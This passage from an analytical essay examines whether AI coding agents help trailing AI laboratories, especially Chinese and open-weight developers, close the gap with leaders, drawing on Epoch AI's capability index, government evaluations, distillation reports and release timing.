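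A limit on how many agents can do useful research at once affects the leader first, because it has more agents. Suppose a leader can afford 10,000 agents and a trailing laboratory 1,000, but the limit is 3,000. The leader's advantage in research falls from ten times to three, though it can still use the spare chips for larger training runs or for customers.

Better tools raise the limit on how many agents can work usefully. Trammell cites Anthropic's work on teams of agents that coordinate with each other. If such tools raised the limit to 6,000, the leader's advantage in the example would rise from threefold to sixfold, while the trailing laboratory, which has only 1,000 agents, would gain nothing. Progress in coordination could therefore widen the gap even if every laboratory had the same tools.

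A trailing laboratory also has to wait for experiments, and larger productivity gains for researchers don't make a training run finish sooner. But it can sometimes skip steps if it learns which method worked for the leader. It may need only one or two rounds of experiments to reproduce a method that took the leader five rounds to find. If the leader keeps the method secret, the trailing laboratory may have to go through most of the same rounds, and extra AI agents will save it little time.

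Nobody knows how close laboratories are to this limit. Trammell suggests giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, to increasingly large groups of agents and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. If progress levelled off at a few hundred agents, a trailing laboratory could compete on problems of that kind with a much smaller budget than the leader's. If progress kept increasing up to tens of thousands of agents, the leader's extra chips would give it a much larger advantage.

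## What the measured gap between leading and trailing developers shows

If AI help lets trailing developers catch up, their models should have moved closer to the leading ones since coding agents came into wide use, around the end of 2025. Chinese models moved closer between December 2025 and July 2026. But they had been even closer in January 2025, before most researchers used agents, and the leaders made an unusually large jump in the autumn of 2026. Several other causes could explain these changes at least as well as AI help can.

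### How Epoch AI measures the gap

The ECI treats benchmarks like exams of different difficulty. As scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, it gives each model an ability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. It then chooses the values that best predict all the known results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

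The method estimates how difficult each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the method's ability scale.

The gap in points on a given day is a simple subtraction. A lag in months needs a further rule, because two models rarely have exactly the same score. Epoch AI has published three averages, each with a different rule:

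| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind US models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Not given |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | 7 points |
| Open-weight behind closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points |

For the Chinese figure, Epoch AI counted two models as equal if their scores were within one point, and measured the gap from the release of the US model that the Chinese one matched. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4.

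The 2026 analysis uses a method more favorable to the follower. For each day, Epoch AI found the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than the best open-weight one, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. The average lag was four months. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would raise it to six.

The rise from three months to four is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. The earlier figure was also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months, according to Epoch AI. The difference between the seven-month Chinese lag and the four-month open-weight lag doesn't show that Chinese developers caught up either. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the open-weight average also includes Llama 3.1, from the American company Meta, which matched the best closed model for a time in 2024. Llama 3.1 shortened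 the average open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one.

### One rule for six releases

To show the trend more clearly, the table below gives, for each model, the time since any rival first scored higher. The scores come from Epoch AI, except for a preliminary one that scaling01 calculated for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026.

| Trailing model | Released | Compared with | Points behind | Months behind |
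|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1 (OpenAI) | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 2.6 | 2.0 |

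Judging by the four Chinese models, the gap seems to have grown during 2025 and then shrunk. Chinese developers therefore appear to have been catching up since agents spread if the comparison starts in December 2025, but to have fallen further behind if it starts with DeepSeek R1.

Small differences in the table may be noise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159, although errors partly cancel when comparing two models scored on the same tests. The table also shows each developer's gap on the day of a release, when it looks smallest. The gap then grows whenever a rival releases a better model, as OpenAI did three days after Kimi K2.6.

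How far behind Kimi K3 is depends heavily on the index. Using the index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index's weight is on agents and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is especially good. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi notes that the model's preliminary ECI score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it may not have been the break in trend that many people saw.

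### Trailing developers in the United States

Some trailing developers are outside China, and some don't publish their models' weights. Meta went from nearly seven months behind to two in the year between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, a bigger improvement than any Chinese developer in the table made.

Meta's engineers presumably used coding agents during that year, but Meta also had far more money than its Chinese competitors and went on what Epoch AI calls a "big hiring spree" for a new AI laboratory. Its progress therefore fits the view that resources determine who catches up, though AI help may also have mattered.

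The American company xAI reached the frontier by spending heavily, before agents could have helped much. Its Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4, level with OpenAI's o3 from April. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, and more than 100 times as much as DeepSeek used for V3.2. GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 a month later, scoring 2.6 points higher.

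### After Fable 5.2

According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Fable 5 had scored 160 in June, so Anthropic gained about a year's worth of points in five months. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. Epoch AI revised the index in November, so scores before and after the revision may not be exactly comparable.

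Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its work on the subject, includes no general comparison of open-weight and closed models after May 2026. A rough upper limit on the gap in early November is about 18 points and eight months, which is how far behind Chinese developers would have been if no Chinese model had improved on Kimi K3. The real figures are probably lower, because other Chinese models have come out since Kimi K3, including Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

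A developer that stayed exactly five months behind Anthropic would have scored about 160 in November, 14 points behind. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average in the spring, so the gap in points can nearly double while the lag in months stays the same.

Forecasters expect the lag to be longer than five months. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 by March 2027. If the first such model arrived that month, it would be nine months behind Fable 5. By extending the trend lines, scaling01 also projected a score of 161 in March 2027.

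Newspapers have reported a much smaller gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates, which averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

A falling percentage gap can be misleading when the tests have a maximum score. Suppose the leader's score rises from 80 to 95 out of 100 and the follower's from 72 to 92. The gap falls from 10% of the leader's score to about 3%, but the follower goes from making 1.4 times as many mistakes as the leader to making 1.6 times as many.

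### Public and private tests

Developers can train their models to do well on a public benchmark, or include its questions in the training data by accident. A private benchmark is harder to prepare for. If trailing developers prepare more for public benchmarks than leading ones do, the public results will understate the gap.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a large difference of this kind for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the frontier. On CAISI's own set of tests, some of them private, it was about eight months behind. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it could not pick tests that made the model look bad. Four of the results were:

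| Benchmark | Access | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | Public | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro nearly matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the public tests and was 16 to 17 points behind on the others. But the public tests were easier for all three models, which left little room for differences. V4 Pro was also 14 points behind Opus 4.6 on hacking challenges that CAISI built from a university's platform. So it may be weak at hard, many-step tasks in general, as well as at tests it had not seen.

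Technical problems can also lower an open-weight model's score on private tests, because evaluators often avoid the developer's own computers to keep the questions secret from it. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap.

Epoch AI has a test that developers are unlikely to prepare for, which uses photographs of partly built IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on it in September 2026. Epoch AI also says its ECI figures may understate the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading developers do not release all their best models.

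If trailing developers prepared as much for public tests in 2025 as in 2026, the gap could look too small in both years, but their apparent progress between those years would still be real. Tests that are harder to prepare for suggest that some of that progress was real. In July 2026 CAISI rated Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That is a six-month lag, compared with eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring.

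The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar narrowing in hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025, but GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and seven on simulated attacks with many steps. These results may not apply to other abilities. In October, Epoch AI used its own index to put the lag in hacking at six to seven months, so there is no clear sign that the narrowing continued.

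### Comparing models within eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that it is a mistake to measure all models on one continuous scale. People design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and it stops being informative once nearly all developers' models do well on it. The researchers divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and test each era's models on benchmarks from that era.

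By their account, the gap moves in cycles, widening when a leading laboratory makes a discovery and narrowing as others work out what it did and copy it. They report that in each new era, open-weight models have matched the first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era.

This account explains why the start date matters so much. DeepSeek copied the idea behind OpenAI's first reasoning models and released R1 soon after them. Agents then gave the leaders a new advantage, which Chinese developers had narrowed by July 2026. The jump to Fable 5.2 could be the start of another cycle, although it is too early to tell.

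Faster copying also doesn't mean followers are getting closer to the current leader. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the first model of an era, and by then the leader may have released several better ones.

Three eras also allow only two comparisons of catch-up time, and the researchers chose the era boundaries and benchmarks already knowing what had happened. They say they chose the tests partly by personal taste.

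### What each view predicts

If AI help levels skill differences, trailing developers should have gained on the leaders after agents spread, especially those with good access to strong models. If it helps experts more, the leaders should have widened their lead even over rivals with the same models and similar budgets. If access and resources matter most, rich trailing developers should have caught up faster than poor ones, and the leaders should have gained most when they had a strong model that others could not use.

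The narrowing among Chinese developers in early 2026 fits the view that AI assistance levels skill differences. The leaders' jump in the autumn fits the view that it rewards expertise, but it also fits the view about access and resources. Meta's quick recovery fits that last view too.

The series cannot show whether levelling helps trailing developers catch up, because the effect would be too small to detect. In the worked example with strong levelling, the trailing laboratory's overall progress became about 16% faster relative to the leader's. If progress is 14 points a year, that adds 2.2 points a year, or about 1.4 points between DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K3. The measured gap fell by 2.5 points over that time. But Epoch AI's 90% range for the average gap in early 2026 ran from 7 to 11 points, so errors in the scores could easily hide a change of 1.4 points.

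Differences between individual companies are also larger than the effect of AI help on trailing developers. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic was improving by 25 ECI points a year, or 18 without its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI was improving by 14.3, Zhipu by 16.2 and Moonshot by 13.8. Anthropic and OpenAI are both leaders with excellent agents, yet their rates differed more than OpenAI's and Moonshot's did. Whatever made Anthropic faster than OpenAI could easily hide a small effect of AI help.

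### Compute, copied methods and staff

Chinese developers made their gains with much less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Export controls limit what Chinese companies can legally buy, but Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

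A shortage of chips should widen the gap, so it could hide a benefit from AI help. If the gap would have grown by 3 points without agents but stayed the same, agents might have helped trailing developers by 3 points. But Epoch AI's guess in April was that the compute gap had not changed much, so it is hard to know how much to correct for the shortage. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

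Published methods help trailing developers catch up. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes Kimi K3 as a product of scaling up known approaches to data, algorithms and tools. Trailing developers can do this without AI help, but agents might make it quicker.

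Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them. Some have moved from OpenAI to smaller rivals such as France's Mistral, and others have left academic research for the richest companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI doubts that staff moves help laboratories with little compute much more than they help the leaders.

### Release dates

The measured gap depends on what companies choose to publish. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In late February, the best public model was about 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model. scaling01 puts the version Anthropic later announced at about 161. If the internal version was as good, Anthropic's real lead over the best open-weight model was nearly 13 points.

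The gap between available models shrank abruptly in June because the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, although Anthropic remained as capable as before. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day. China AI Dispatch (2026) notes that GLM-5.2 then ranked first on a coding leaderboard among the models people could still use.

When leading developers are worried about dangerous abilities, they probably release models more slowly than trailing developers do. scaling01 thinks American laboratories' more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the true lag. Companies can also delay a model because they are short of chips to serve it. These delays don't affect how good their researchers' own tools are, so the measured gap between public models may narrow just when the leaders' internal advantage is greatest.

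### Distillation and research help

American officials instead attribute much of China's progress to distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that an American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique, and two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

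A trailing laboratory can use a rival's stronger model for distillation or for research help. Suppose it wants its own model to become better at fixing software. To distil the rival's model, it would collect that model's solutions to many thousands of bugs and train its own model to produce similar ones. For research help, its engineers would ask the rival's model to write a program that generates bugs, tests attempted fixes and rewards the ones that work. Their own model would then learn by trial and error with that program.

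Distillation passes on a stronger model's abilities directly, so its benefit depends on how good that model is and how many useful answers the laboratory can collect from it. Fairly few answers can be enough. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek R1 can be distilled with about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. The laboratory's staff still need to know how to collect and filter the data.

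Research help affects the laboratory's people and programs, and can improve things that never appear in a rival's answers, such as how efficiently a training run uses its chips. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is about as good as Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, so Moonshot may now be able to get some of this help from its own model.

Some uses fall between the two. For example, a laboratory can use a stronger model to grade its own model's answers, then train its model on those grades. The weaker model learns from the stronger model's grades without copying its answers.

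The two explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. A laboratory that relies on distillation should do best at tasks for which it could collect many good answers, and may do worse where the rival's model refuses to answer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was far behind at exploiting software flaws. American models' safeguards limit what they reveal about that subject, so there would be fewer answers to copy.

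Research help should instead show up as more experiments per researcher, fewer failed training runs or better results from the same chips. Outsiders can rarely measure these. They can see benchmark scores, but those reflect both routes.

### What trailing developers say about agents

There seems to be no detailed first-hand account from trailing developers of how much rivals' agents help them. They have reasons to say little. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors, and a Chinese company that praised an American assistant might encourage politicians to cut off its access.

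According to Buteau's summary of an article in the newsletter Tech Buzz China, AI-written code has become the default at Chinese technology companies, with engineers supervising. Buteau does not say in the summary which models wrote the code. A comment on Sentinel's blog describes Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as commercial users of OpenAI's and Google's models, but commercial use could mean anything from customer service to AI research.

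Even a frank statement from a developer would be hard to interpret unless it separated these uses. A useful account would give the share of research code that agents wrote, whose models the agents ran on, and how the number of completed experiments changed. OpenAI has published some figures of this kind about itself. If Moonshot, Meta or xAI published similar figures, researchers could compare how intensively leading and trailing developers use agents, though not yet how much each gains.

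### Learning from sudden changes in access

A sudden loss of access to AI models could show how much a laboratory had been gaining from them. Researchers used Italy's block on ChatGPT to study programmers in this way. The best recent opportunity was the withdrawal of Anthropic's two strongest models from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Laboratories that had used them lost access at once, for a reason unrelated to their own research.

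The ECI is no use for studying such a short interruption. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains only about 0.7 points in 19 days, and a trailing laboratory's loss would be a fraction of that. Daily records of work would be much more sensitive. Researchers could count completed experiments or accepted code changes and calculate:

effect of losing access = change at laboratories that lost the model − change at laboratories that did not use it

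The second term removes anything that affected everyone, such as a holiday. Some developers publish part of their code on GitHub, so outsiders could try a rough version, but the code used to train frontier models is usually private.

To learn whether AI assistance levels skill differences, researchers would also have to compare experts with less experienced engineers in the same laboratory. Whichever group's output fell more when the model became unavailable had probably been gaining more from it. Comparing laboratories alone would not show this, because one laboratory may have used the model more than another.

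The calculation would measure the effect of losing the best model, not all AI help. Most laboratories could have switched to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or an OpenAI model. From 13 June they could also have used GLM-5.2, which scored within a point of Opus 4.8 on a test of long coding tasks. A small fall in output might therefore mean the substitutes were good.

Timing could help separate the effects of research assistance from those of distillation. Engineers who lose an agent should complete less work within days. A laboratory that loses its source of training data may continue normally for weeks because it has already stored many answers, and the damage will appear only in its next model. Daily output therefore mostly reflects research assistance, while the next model's benchmark score reflects both.

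Restricting only one of the two uses would be even more informative. Anthropic's abandoned plan to make Fable 5 worse at frontier AI development would have reduced research help while leaving most other answers available to copy. A limit on bulk collection of answers could reduce copying while preserving research help, if it left ordinary coding sessions alone. The seller could apply either restriction to some customers a few weeks before others and compare the two groups, provided it told customers about the change.

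Gains in access also allow useful comparisons. If ByteDance's talks with Microsoft lead to a larger contract, its teams may receive more capacity at different times. The company could then compare teams that had already expanded their use with similar teams that were still waiting. It would need to record which teams used the models to write code and which to produce training data. Without that record, either use could explain a better ByteDance model the following year.
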